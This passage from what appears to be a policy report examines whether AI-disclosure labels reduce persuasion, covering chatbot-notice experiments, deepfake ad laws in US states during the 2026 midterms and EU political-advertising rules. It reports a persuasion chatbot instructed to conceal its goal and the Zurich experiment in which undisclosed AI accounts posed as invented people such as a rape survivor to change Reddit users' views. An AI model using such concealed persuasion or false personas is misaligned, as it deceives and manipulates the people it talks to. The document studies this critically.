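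The first group saw no notice. The second saw a card for at least ten seconds before the chat, with the Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that the conversation partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person". A banner repeated the message throughout the conversation. The third group saw the same card with an added highlighted box, which carried the warning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and the position the chatbot would argue for. Below the box, the card showed the opening of the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its goal, and a note that the chatbot would use facts, evidence and expert opinion.

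| | No notice | AI notice | AI notice and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed in the chat, with phrases such as "I doubt" | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The notice could still have had an effect even though the first two groups had similar results, because a study can easily miss a modest one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which can show that any effect is smaller than a chosen size. They set that size at 3.7 points in either direction before collecting data. Two separate checks then ruled out that the notice reduced persuasion by 3.7 points or more, or increased it by that much.

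The limit of 3.7 points was generous, at nearly 30% of the chatbot's effect. A notice that removed a quarter of that effect would be well worth having, yet it would fall within the limit. But the data were more precise than the limit required. After adjusting for people's initial views and the issue they discussed, the researchers estimated a difference of 0.06 points, with a plausible range from 2.0 points less persuasion to 2.1 points more. Even a reduction of 2.0 points would be only about a sixth of the chatbot's effect.

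The most likely reason is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. Almost everyone in the group without a notice recognised the chatbot as an AI, and 29.5% of that group remembered a label they had never seen. In the second group, 97.8% recalled the notice, so few had overlooked it. The researchers think people recognised the AI by its polished, fact-filled replies. Members of a paid survey panel may also be more likely to expect a chatbot than voters who get a text at home.

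The intent disclosure did give people new information, and it reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with no notice, with a plausible range of 4.4 to 9.2. The estimate was a reduction for all 60 issues. People who saw the disclosure argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They felt about five points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale, but no angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign and favoured stronger penalties for it. The AI notice alone had none of these effects.

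About a fifth of the third group could not correctly recall the intent disclosure afterwards. The researchers estimate that the disclosure reduced the chatbot's effect by about 8.6 points among people who took it in. An average effect of 6.3 points remained across the whole group, so the chatbot still persuaded people who had read that it would try to.

False claims explain little of the chatbot's effect. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of its 12,681 claims as accurate, a far higher share than for GPT-4o with the same style of instructions in the *Science* study. The newer model probably explains the difference, though the researchers did not compare the two directly. The intent disclosure therefore halved the effect of mostly true information.

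Some features of the study make it hard to say how well a real intent disclosure would work. The card disclosed the chatbot's goal, its method and its orders to conceal the goal, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. People may be put off more by learning that a chatbot has orders to hide something than by learning that it supports a road toll. The researchers used one model with one persuasive style, and chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. They recruited British adults, to whom the EU's law does not apply. Each person saw the disclosure only once, and people who saw such cards every week might stop reading them.

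Unlike voters at home, participants had to complete two rounds of conversation before they could continue the survey. They were also paid to take part, which may be why few dropped out when they saw the card. If the disclosure made many voters ignore the text or stop early, it would reduce a campaign's influence by more than the experiment shows.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also studied attitudes to campaign contact. They found that describing the campaigner as an AI did not make Americans or Britons less willing to take part, even though they judged the contact more harshly. Describing the aim as persuasion reduced willingness in Britain by 0.23 on a seven-point scale. The drop in the United States was similar but could have been due to chance. Willingness was low to begin with, partly because every description involved a campaign that disagreed with the respondent on an issue they cared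 about. These results suggest that neither notice would drive many people away before the conversation began.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether AI damages a campaign's reputation. In the earlier one, respondents trusted the organisation less if it used a chatbot than if it used a human. In the later one, the AI notice did not change people's opinion of the campaign. The results probably differ because the earlier study compared people who expected a machine with people who expected a human, while in the later one everyone talked to a machine and nearly everyone realised it.

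### Labels on text, posts and advertisements

An experiment on written messages suggests that an AI label can fail even when people don't already know that they are dealing with an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Everyone who read about a given policy read the same text. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

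In the group without a label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The label therefore gave many readers new information, and nearly everyone who saw it believed it. The messages moved support by about ten points on average, and the AI label changed that by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a plausible range of about two points either way. Messages labelled as written by a human expert moved support about one point more than those labelled as written by AI, which could have been chance. Labels did not change how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

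One explanation from Gallegos and colleagues is that the messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which readers can find convincing whoever wrote them. A personal story might lose more of its persuasive force if readers learned that a machine had made it up. The label's wording may also have helped the AI messages, since "expert AI model" is more flattering than "AI-generated". Few people held firm views on the policies. Older people, however, responded about three points less favourably to a message with the AI label than to one with the human label.

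Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 study with a similar result for conversations. An AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about equally whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a human. For factual arguments, knowing that the source is an AI seems to matter little, even when people are learning it for the first time. In the British experiment, learning the campaign's purpose was what made a difference.

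A label can even mislead people about accuracy. In Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks*, 433 people in China read eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, four true and four false, all written by GPT-4. Some posts carried a red warning that software had detected AI-generated content. The warning made true posts seem less credible, by about 0.2 on a five-point scale, and false posts seem more credible.

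Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which would help a false claim that sounds factual, but also with coldness, which would hurt a careful explanation. They did not test this. The study covered eight posts on two topics in the spring of 2024, and the researchers deliberately chose false posts that an earlier panel had found fairly unconvincing. They measured whether people believed a post, not whether it changed their minds on a policy. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat an AI label as a sign of low quality, since the label describes only how a text was made, not whether it is true.

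In 2024, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about 1,000 Americans advertisements for fictional candidates, some with AI disclaimers modelled on state laws. The disclaimers made viewers think less of the candidate who ran the advertisement, especially if it attacked an opponent. This reaction may discourage deceptive deepfakes, but it also gives candidates a reason to use AI without disclosing it.

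These results are more consistent than they may seem. An advertisement is meant to make viewers trust a candidate and what they see on the screen, so a warning that the pictures are artificial bears directly on both. A message full of research findings is meant to persuade people through its argument, which the label does not change.

### Accounts that pass for people

The chatbot experiments leave out the important case where people have no idea that an AI might be involved. Researchers at the University of Zurich studied this case on Reddit between late 2024 and early 2025. They posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the forum r/changemyview without telling its users, who post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

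Some of the accounts claimed personal experience that an AI could not have, among them a supposed rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model estimated the user's age, sex, politics and other traits from earlier posts, and the AI tailored its argument to them. According to the researchers' draft paper, AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as ordinary users' comments. Tailored comments did hardly better than untailored ones, much as in the experiments on personal data. The draft also reported that users never voiced a suspicion that the accounts were run by an AI.

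The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. They complained to the university and pointed out that the forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish the results formally. The draft's comparison with human users is weak evidence because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI replies.

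A notice would have made much more difference here than in the British survey. An argument that begins with the writer's own rape or skin colour depends on a person having written it. Readers who knew that a machine had written it could dismiss the story as invented and still consider the rest of the argument. The moderators could also have removed the comments at once. No experiment has measured how persuasive the comments would have been with a notice, but it would have ended a deception that the survey participants never faced.

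Article 50 covers AI accounts on social networks that interact directly with people. It might not have covered the Zurich researchers even if it had applied in 2025. The AI Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the European Commission confirms that such researchers need not give the chatbot notice, though data protection law and research ethics still apply. A campaign that copied the experiment could not use that exclusion. It might argue that voters were dealing with a person because staff had reviewed and posted every comment, as the Zurich researchers said they had done. That argument looks weak when the account presents an invented person, but no regulator or court has ruled on it yet.

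Enforcement is the greater difficulty, because a campaign that invents a rape survivor to win an argument is unlikely to disclose that she is a chatbot. The labelling duty mainly lets authorities fine such a campaign after someone has exposed it, and exposing it is hard if nobody suspects anything. Machine-readable marks could help platforms find AI comments, but only if the marks survive copying and the campaign uses a model that adds them.

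### What people are owed

One objection to the experiments is that they measure the wrong thing. A patient has a right to know whether a surgeon or a student will operate, even if most patients would agree either way. Similarly, a voter may be entitled to know that she is confiding in a machine, whether or not it changes her mind about the toll. The European Commission's reasons for Article 50 include personal autonomy and human dignity, as well as reducing manipulation and helping people decide how far to trust what they read.

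This is a good reason to keep the chatbot notice. One sentence at the start of a conversation takes almost no time to read and, in the British experiment, did not reduce the campaign's influence. It protects the few people who would otherwise think they were talking to a person, and such people may well be more common among voters who get a text from an unknown number than among survey participants. But this argument does not support the further claim that the notice protects people from manipulation. The experiments are the right evidence on that question, and their results are discouraging.

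If voters are entitled to know that they are talking to a machine, they also seem entitled to know that it has been instructed to win their votes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would add a notice of this intent to the AI label, using the EU's rules on political advertising as a model.

The intent disclosure in the experiment showed the real instructions, but a campaign could show a harmless summary instead, and voters could not check it. Even the full instructions might reveal little. A campaign could use a second model to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies, as in the *Science* study, without including this in the instructions. To be useful, a disclosure duty would therefore have to cover the whole system, and an inspector would need the power to examine it.

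Honest campaigns would also lose the most. If the toll committee complied and lost half its persuasive effect, as in the British experiment, the generous estimate of 800 new Yes votes would fall to about 400. A No campaign that described its chatbot as a neutral information service would lose nothing until somebody caught it. Human canvassers also have instructions to win votes, but they would not have to hand over their briefing notes.

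Whether the lost votes are a harm depends on why people resist. The chatbot in the experiment made mostly true claims, but only ones that favoured one side. A listener who had thought it was neutral would be right to give its arguments less weight after learning otherwise. But she might also reject good evidence because she disliked being a target. People counterargued more, which suggests that they thought harder, though their colder feelings also suggest some dislike. To find out which mattered more, researchers would have to vary the quality of the arguments and see whether disclosure makes people reject weak ones more often than strong ones.

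An intent disclosure might help even before any voter reads it, because campaigns would have a reason to write instructions they were willing to show. In the experiment, the order to conceal the goal may have been the most damaging line on the card, and a campaign could delete it. The toll committee would have to either let voters see its instruction about the outer districts or let the chatbot mention the cost to commuters without being asked.

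## American state labels for AI political ads in the 2026 midterms

In the United States, each state decides whether AI-generated political ads need a label. The November 2026 midterms were the first large test of these laws. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Most of the ads researchers identified had no AI label. Many may still have been legal, because some states have no labelling law and most of the others require labels only on deceptive images, voices and video of real people.

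### What the state laws require

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, listed the laws that 26 states had passed by the end of 2025. Twenty-four of the states required a disclosure, while Texas and Minnesota banned certain deepfakes outright. By June 2026 more than 30 states had such laws, and *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* lists Maryland as another with a ban. In these three states, a label does not by itself make a banned deepfake legal, though it might help a campaign argue that it never meant to deceive.

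The laws differ widely in when they apply and what an offender risks.

| State | Rule | When it applies | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Ban | 30 days before an election | Up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $4,000, or both |
| Mississippi | Label | 90 days before an election | Up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both |
| Colorado | Label | 90 days before an election | At least 10% of what the sponsor paid to advertise the deepfake |
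| New York | Label | All year | Damages and legal costs, if a candidate sues |
| Oregon | Label | All year | A fine of up to $10,000 |

Sixteen of the 26 laws apply only during a set period before an election, most often 90 days. Under a 90-day rule, a candidate could run an unlabelled deepfake of her November opponent until 5 August, unless a primary triggered the rule earlier. Texas has the shortest period. A deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate there, appeared before the Republican runoff in late May, and KEYT pointed out that the general election was still months away. The video still carried the words "AI GENERATED", perhaps because most social media platforms have their own disclosure rules for political ads.

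### Oregon's law and the Lockwood videos

Oregon's law, Senate Bill 1571, passed in 2024 with large majorities in both chambers. VanderHart (2026) reported in *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* that the law's first test came only in 2026.

The law covers "a depiction that a reasonable person would believe is of a real individual" doing or saying something they did not. The depiction must also give people a materially different impression than the unaltered original would. An AI-generated crowd of strangers therefore needs no label, and neither does a speech that a chatbot wrote for the candidate to read herself. The EU's rule also covers realistic videos of invented people.

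Oregon's labelling duty applies to campaigns all year, so they cannot avoid it by publishing early. Like Oregon, many other states leave out ordinary social media users, according to The Express Tribune (2026), although Gueorguieva and colleagues read the state laws as applying to the general public too. The difference could matter a good deal in cases like the race for mayor of Los Angeles, where a supporter made the AI videos that drew attention to the candidate Spencer Pratt, including one that showed him as Batman.

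If Oregon's investigators decide that a campaign has broken the state's labelling law for AI political ads, they can take the campaign to court, where a judge can impose a fine. The law exempts satire and parody.

Jonathan Lockwood, who sought the Republican nomination for a congressional seat, posted several unlabelled AI videos on Facebook. In one, the Democratic incumbent, Janelle Bynum, gives a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. In another, she and Governor Tina Kotek threaten terrified children in what looks like a Satanic ritual. Kotek's eyes glow red, and a statue of a winged goat bleeds from the mouth. By early July, that video had more than 300,000 views on Facebook.

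On 15 May Mary Doyle, a Democrat running in a different district, asked the state to investigate. Lockwood lost his primary that month. As of 9 July the Secretary of State's office was still investigating and had not gone to court. Lockwood denies breaking the law and calls the complaint an attempt at censorship. In his written reply to election officials, he relied on the exemption for satire.

He has a fair case under the wording of the law. Hardly anybody could think the governor of Oregon had taken part in the scene with the goat, and people commenting under the videos quickly recognised them as AI. But under this test, a campaign can avoid the label by making its fake more outrageous. The EU avoids this problem by requiring a lighter label for satire.

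In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), Travis Ridout, a political scientist who helps run the largest count of AI ads, says the misinformation in such ads may influence even voters who recognise them as AI. The reasonable-person test covers only whether people believe the pictures, not whether they come away with a false idea of what the candidate has done.

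Oregon had a second investigation open, into whether a candidate for a county commission had used AI-generated images of herself in her campaign materials. Flattering pictures of this kind are much easier to mistake for real ones than Lockwood's videos are, so they fit the law's definition better, although they seem less likely to mislead voters about anything important.

### Blakeman's ad in New York

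The New York complaint concerns a more realistic ad. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, ran a 43-second video in which two AI-generated figures walk through a park and introduce themselves as Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, and Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor Blakeman was trying to unseat. Small text throughout the video discloses that Blakeman's campaign paid for it, but nothing discloses the use of AI, according to *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026).

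The state Democratic Party complained to New York's Board of Elections in August. Goldin's report of 25 September describes the breach as the party's allegation, not a finding by the board. Under New York's 2024 law, candidates can also sue for damages, and in most states they can ask a court to order the removal of deepfakes of them. A court order could change what voters see sooner than a fine could, but someone has to pay for the lawsuit during the campaign.

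Both complaints came from Democrats and concerned Republicans. This leaves enforcement open to charges of bias, though it is not in itself a sign of bias, since Republicans ran most of the AI ads. In a statement, Lockwood described the Oregon law as "passed by the Democrats" to stifle speech, even though it had bipartisan support. Both states also rely heavily on opponents to notice and report breaches. Opponents have good reason to watch for deepfakes of themselves, but less reason to spend time on misleading pictures that don't harm them.

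### How many ads had a label

In May, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a research group that tracks American political advertising, published its first count of AI ads. The count covers broadcast television, streaming services and websites.

| Count published | AI ads found | Spending | Share of ads with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
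| 15 October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million | Under 30% |

In the 2024 campaigns, the group had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads. The 2026 sums were still modest for American politics. In the two weeks to 11 October, spending for the two parties' Senate candidates alone came to $463 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

Part of the fall in the share of labelled ads may come from better counting rather than lower compliance. In May the researchers found ads through news reports, by searching for AI disclaimers and by watching for obvious deepfakes. Searching for disclaimers favours labelled ads, and these methods could easily miss a subtle unlabelled one. The group's own coders had only just begun looking for AI in the ads. By September they had flagged many more, which would naturally include more without labels. If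 the first 33 ads stayed on the list, only about 27% of the 131 added over the summer had a label.

More expensive AI ads were less likely to have a disclaimer. The Wesleyan Media Project found that in September, 69% of the ads had no disclaimer, and those ads accounted for 78% of the spending. The researchers stress that their totals are too low, because they cannot be sure of finding every ad that used AI. The true share with a disclaimer is probably lower than these figures suggest, since most of the ads they missed had none.

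These figures do not measure how many campaigns broke the law. To count violations, the researchers would have to establish where and when each ad ran and whether it showed a real person doing something that never happened. Higginbotham (2026) reported in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* that AI ads ran in Kansas's Senate race and a Missouri House race, and that neither state requires a label. Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, and few state laws require a label for that.

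In October, Republican campaigns and committees ran 81% of the AI ads and accounted for 88% of the spending. Ridout's explanation is that Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favourably to AI, partly because President Trump and other party leaders have supported the industry. A stricter labelling law would therefore have mostly affected Republicans in 2026, which may make such laws harder to pass with votes from both parties.

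### The price of leaving out a label

A one-line label costs a campaign almost nothing to add, but it may lose the campaign votes if viewers think less of the candidate, as they did in the New York University experiment. A campaign that ignores the law faces a penalty only if somebody complains and a regulator or court acts.

Sponsors spent about $620,000 on the average AI ad in Wesleyan's October count. Oregon's maximum fine would be less than 2% of that. Under Colorado's law, the minimum penalty for a deepfake with the same budget would be $62,000. Colorado's approach makes more sense for expensive television ads, since the penalty grows with the amount spent on promotion. It would do little about videos like Lockwood's if he spent nothing promoting them, because the minimum would then be $100 per violation.

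Prison is a stronger threat in principle, but Gueorguieva and colleagues report that there has been too little litigation over the disclosure laws to set a precedent for which uses of AI they cover. Until a court settles that, a cautious campaign may label material unnecessarily, while a bolder one can reasonably expect to go unpunished for omitting the label.

### Do campaigns use less AI where there is a law?

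Gueorguieva and colleagues at the University of Washington examined whether the laws affected campaigns' everyday material. They collected website text, e-mails and posts on X from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025, for offices from mayor to US senator. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 pieces of text as AI-generated, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini flagged 6.1% of about 105,000 images.

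Two of the researchers then read 505 randomly chosen X posts with an image that the detector had flagged. None had a disclosure from the candidate or from X. The team found only one disclosure on the campaign websites, a statement that the site contained AI content.

This is good evidence that campaigns rarely volunteer the information, but much weaker evidence that they broke the law. The researchers did not try to judge whether any post was deceptive enough to need a label, and an AI-drawn flag or a cartoon of an opponent usually needs none. They also collected posts from five months before election day to one month after it, while the typical law covers only the three months before election day.

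Most of the candidates may not have been required to label AI images. According to the study, 10.9% of those with data from X ran under a disclosure law and 48.3% under a ban. The second figure looks too high, because only Texas and Minnesota had bans. Even if the two figures were swapped, more than half of the candidates would not have had to label AI images.

The image detector's errors add to the doubt. The researchers tested it on 340 images from an earlier study, half of them AI-generated. Of all 340 images, it classified 78.3% correctly, missed AI in 16.5% and wrongly flagged 5.2% as AI-generated. The wrongly flagged images were about 18 of the 170 real ones, or roughly one in ten.

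In the test, the detector wrongly flagged a larger share of real images than the 6.1% it flagged among the campaigns' images. At that error rate, it would have flagged more of the campaigns' images than it did even if no campaign had used AI. Campaign photographs are presumably easier to recognise as real than the test images were, so the error rate was probably lower in practice, but the test does not show how much lower. An unknown number of the 505 posts may have contained ordinary photographs, which no law requires anyone to label. The detector also missed about a third of the AI images in the test, so the campaigns may have posted other AI images that it missed.

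The text results are more reliable, because independent evaluations have found that Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI. But state election laws mainly cover pictures, sound and video, so an AI-written policy page usually needs no label.

To test the laws, the researchers measured how much of each candidate's material the detectors attributed to AI. They compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, allowing for changes in other states over the same years. Across all offices, they found no detectable difference. The plausible range included both a modest reduction and a small increase, so the laws may have had an effect the study could not detect. Detector errors make this more likely, because errors that are equally common everywhere tend to hide real differences between states.

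Candidates for federal office used slightly less AI under a state law, but the researchers warn that this does not show that the laws caused the reduction. The result also depends on a small number of unusual cases, because 938 of the 956 federal candidates in their tables ran in 2024, so very few states had federal races both before and after a law took effect. The estimated reduction for state candidates was only a little smaller, but it could have been due to chance. The study therefore gives little reason to think that federal candidates responded to the laws and state candidates did not.

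In a simpler comparison, candidates in states with a law used slightly more AI than candidates in other states. The most likely explanation is that legislators pass laws where campaigns already use AI.

The study has no data on video, where deepfakes can do the most damage and where the 2026 campaigns spent their money, and it ends before the midterms. A law that doesn't change the number of AI pictures on X could still deter a television producer from showing an opponent saying invented words, which is closer to what the legislators wanted. Nobody has yet measured whether the laws have this effect.

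### Federal action

*Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported in late October that no federal rule specifically covered AI in political ads during the campaign. The best-known federal penalty concerns a phone call. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters heard an AI imitation of President Biden's voice telling them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones, fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which carried them, agreed to pay $1 million. Kramer's fine was for faking the caller's number, so he could have faced it even if a person had imitated Biden's voice. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

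In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI voices count as artificial voices under robocall law, so callers generally need consent to use them. That July it proposed on-air disclosures for AI content in political ads on radio and television, but it had not adopted the proposal by the midterms. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, decided in September 2024 not to write new rules for AI. It said its existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

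In October 2026 Representative Shontel Brown proposed a national label for simulated or altered video and audio of candidates. A campaign could use either the words "AI Disclaimer" or a symbol modelled on the copyright sign. One national rule would close the gaps in Kansas and Missouri and spare campaigns from checking dozens of state laws.

Others in Washington have tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. So far the First Amendment has been a bigger obstacle to the states' election laws, and courts have struck down California's and Hawaii's on those grounds.

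### Chatbots that need no label

If the toll referendum took place in Oregon, the Yes committee would need to label a realistic AI video of the mayor praising the toll. Its chatbot could text 200,000 voters without a label because it imitates no real person and its messages contain no pictures or sound. An invented quotation from the mayor might mislead voters just as badly in a text message as in a video, but neither Oregon's law, which is about images and recordings, nor Brown's bill would cover the text message.

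North Dakota and California go further by requiring campaigns to disclose the use of a virtual assistant, though neither state's notice would reveal the assistant's instructions. This matters because campaigns already pay for AI to contact voters. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that 129 candidates in their data had reported spending on AI tools. The most common suppliers were Prompt.io and CallTime AI, and most of the tools were for outreach or logistics. Only four candidates had paid for a tool that generates images or other graphics. Many others may have used free image generators, which do not appear in spending reports.

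The researchers suggest making campaigns itemise their spending on AI and say what they used it for. Washington State already requires some of this disclosure for ads with synthetic media, including the supplier, price and target audience. If a state extended the requirement to outreach, the toll committee would have to report its texting company, and the No campaign and journalists could then ask what the chatbot was telling people. The report would not include the chatbot's conversations or instructions, and would be of little use to voters if it came out after polling day.

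## The EU's limits on targeted political advertising

The EU's main law on political advertising, *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), covers who pays for an ad and how a campaign chooses who will see it, whereas American states regulate what an AI-made political ad shows. The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Paid political ads must name their sponsor, and campaigns may use people's personal data to target ads online only if those people have agreed. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU shortly before the rules took effect, so the rules have not really been tested on the platforms where targeting was easiest.

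### What counts as a political advertisement

Anything that a party, candidate, office-holder or campaign organisation puts out counts as political advertising unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else counts if it is both likely and designed to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of a law. A charity or company that pays to promote its position paper on a bill is therefore a political advertiser. Official instructions on how to vote are exempt, and so are personal opinions and journalism unless somebody else pays for them. A draft of the European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) gives a campaign about preventing illness as an example of what would probably not count, so the health agency could keep writing to people about flu jabs.

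Most of the duties apply only when a campaign pays somebody to prepare, place or deliver the ad. A post that a party's own staff write and publish on the party's account needs no label, but it must carry one if the party pays the platform to show it to more people. The limits on personal data apply in both cases.

### The label, the notice and the archive

The publisher of a political ad, such as a newspaper, billboard company or online platform, must label it as political. The label names the sponsor, anyone who controls the sponsor, and the vote or bill the ad concerns. It also states whether the ad was targeted and where to find a longer transparency notice. If the sponsor's information is incomplete and the publisher cannot quickly correct it, the publisher must not run the ad.

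Online ads and their notices must also go into a public European archive and stay there until seven years after the ad last ran. The European Commission launched a pilot version on 12 October 2026, a year after the regulation took effect. Publishers do not have to use the archive until the first full version opens.

In the three months before a vote, advertising firms may provide political advertising services only to EU citizens, permanent residents who can vote in it, and EU-based organisations that are not ultimately controlled from outside the EU. This is a weak barrier, because the firms rely on the sponsor's declaration and need to question it only if it is obviously wrong.

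Fines for breaching the transparency rules can reach 6% of the offender's annual income, budget or turnover. If the Yes committee had a budget of €500,000, its maximum fine would be €30,000. Data protection authorities can impose much larger fines for breaches of the targeting rules, up to €20 million or, for companies, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is more.

### Which personal data a campaign may use

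An organisation may use someone's personal data to target online political ads only if it collected the data from that person, which rules out data bought from a broker. The person must also explicitly consent to the use of their data for political advertising, separately from any other consent. People must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and anyone who refuses must get an equivalent version of the service without political ads.

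The regulation bars any profiling that uses sensitive data, even with the person's consent. Sensitive data include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. The ban also covers inferences, so a campaign that infers someone's religion from the pages she visits is using sensitive data even if it guesses wrong.

These limits would have applied to some ordinary campaigning. Denk, a Dutch party that mostly represents minority communities, used to pay Facebook to show its ads to people interested in Arabic pop music, Turkish television dramas and couscous, according to Bloomberg's *Dutch Far Right Gets Unexpected Boost From AI, Political Ad Ban* (2025). Targeting those interests comes close to targeting people by ethnic origin, so the regulation would probably have forbidden it even if Meta had kept selling the ads.

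The same conditions apply when software, rather than the campaign, uses personal data to decide who sees an ad. Platforms routinely do this to increase an ad's reach, and the audience can differ from the one the sponsor intended. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) examined this problem in more than 110,000 Facebook and Instagram ads from the 2024 European elections.

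Campaigns may not target anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age. Where the voting age is 18, this rule protects people until they turn 17 but still lets campaigns target those about to vote for the first time. Campaigns don't have to collect extra data to find out who is too young.

Parties and charities may still send newsletters to their members, former members and subscribers, as long as they don't use personal data to sort the recipients further. Ads that use no personal data, such as an ad about tolls shown beside every article about traffic, don't require consent.

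The law is a broad response to detailed targeting, which was fairly rare. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025), an opinion article by a researcher who had studied targeting in more than 113 elections, reports that ads with three or more targeting criteria took only about 7% of the budget in the median election. Campaigns most often used a single criterion, typically location. If a platform works out people's location from their personal data, a mayoral candidate targeting only her own city needs the same consent as a campaign that combines a dozen traits.

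### A notice for the road toll

Suppose the Yes committee pays a local newspaper to run an AI-written ad in its app. The newspaper has asked its readers how old they are and whether they drive to work, and some have agreed to let it use their answers for political ads. The notice, with invented details, would look roughly like this.

| Item | What the notice would contain |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | The Yes committee's name, e-mail and address |
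| Control and payment | Any company that controls the committee, or that pays for the ad in its place |
| Vote | The road-toll referendum, with a link to official voting information |
| Dates | 1 to 14 May |
| Money | €3,000 for this ad and €90,000 for the campaign, with the method of calculation; private money from inside the EU |
| Audience | Adults who said they drive to work, and the number who received the ad |
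| Data used | Age and means of travel, both from the newspaper's own form |
| Purpose of the targeting | To tell drivers about shorter queues |
| Use of AI in targeting | Software favoured the readers most likely to tap on the ad |
| Response | Number of views and taps |
| Earlier versions | None suspended for breaking the rules |
| Rights and complaints | Links for withdrawing consent, reading the targeting policy and reporting the ad |

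The notice would not reveal that an AI wrote the ad, because the regulation covers the use of AI only in targeting and delivery. It might not name the toll-gate company either. The notice must name the company if it controls the committee or pays the newspaper directly. If the company only donates most of the committee's money, the notice need only state that the money is private and whether it comes from inside or outside the EU. The notice would not tell voters that the company hopes to run the gates, though national rules on campaign donations might still expose the company.

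### Is the toll chatbot covered?

The regulation's articles do not mention chatbots. If the committee's own staff ran the chatbot without a paid advertising service, its messages would need no label or notice, but there is a good case that they would if a firm such as Convos ran it. The European Union's definition of political advertising covers messages delivered "by any means", an organisation that exists only to win a referendum is a political actor, and the committee would be paying the firm to write and deliver its messages. The regulation's introduction exempts text messages and phone calls from the transparency rules only if no political advertising service is involved.

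The firm could argue that it supplies computer services, which the introduction lists among the exempt "ancillary" services. This argument fits a company that only sells access to a language model and has no direct influence on the campaign's message, but it is weak for a firm whose system writes the replies.

A better objection is that a conversation with a chatbot is not an advertisement. The label, the notice and the archive all depend on a finished ad that a publisher can check before anyone sees it, but a chatbot writes each reply only after the voter has asked something. Publicly archiving thousands of these conversations would also expose what voters had told the chatbot about themselves.

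A court could treat only the opening message as the advertisement. That would fit the wording fairly well, since the committee writes this message in advance and sends it to many people. The voter would see the sponsor's name in it. But the archive would contain only that message, so the chatbot's arguments and its instruction about commuters from the outer districts would stay hidden.

The targeting rules could be a bigger problem for the campaign. If text messages count as online advertising, the campaign breaks these rules whatever the chatbot writes, because the committee did not collect the electoral roll or its car-ownership file from the voters themselves. The regulation does not define "online", and an ordinary text travels over the telephone network while a WhatsApp message travels over the internet. The wording leaves room for a voter's protection to depend on that difference, although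 that would be odd.

If the voter tells the chatbot that she votes Green, she has revealed a political opinion, which is sensitive data. A chatbot that then chose arguments to appeal to Green voters might be profiling her unlawfully, even with her consent, although human canvassers routinely tailor their arguments in the same way. The committee could argue that the chatbot is answering her rather than targeting her, since targeting means directing an ad at selected people or excluding others. That seems the more sensible view of a single conversation, but it is much less convincing if the committee stores her answer and uses it to decide what to send her later.

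The regulation probably limits whom a chatbot may contact more than what it may say. The limit on contact may be more important, since personal data did little to improve chatbots' arguments in experiments.

### Google and Meta withdraw

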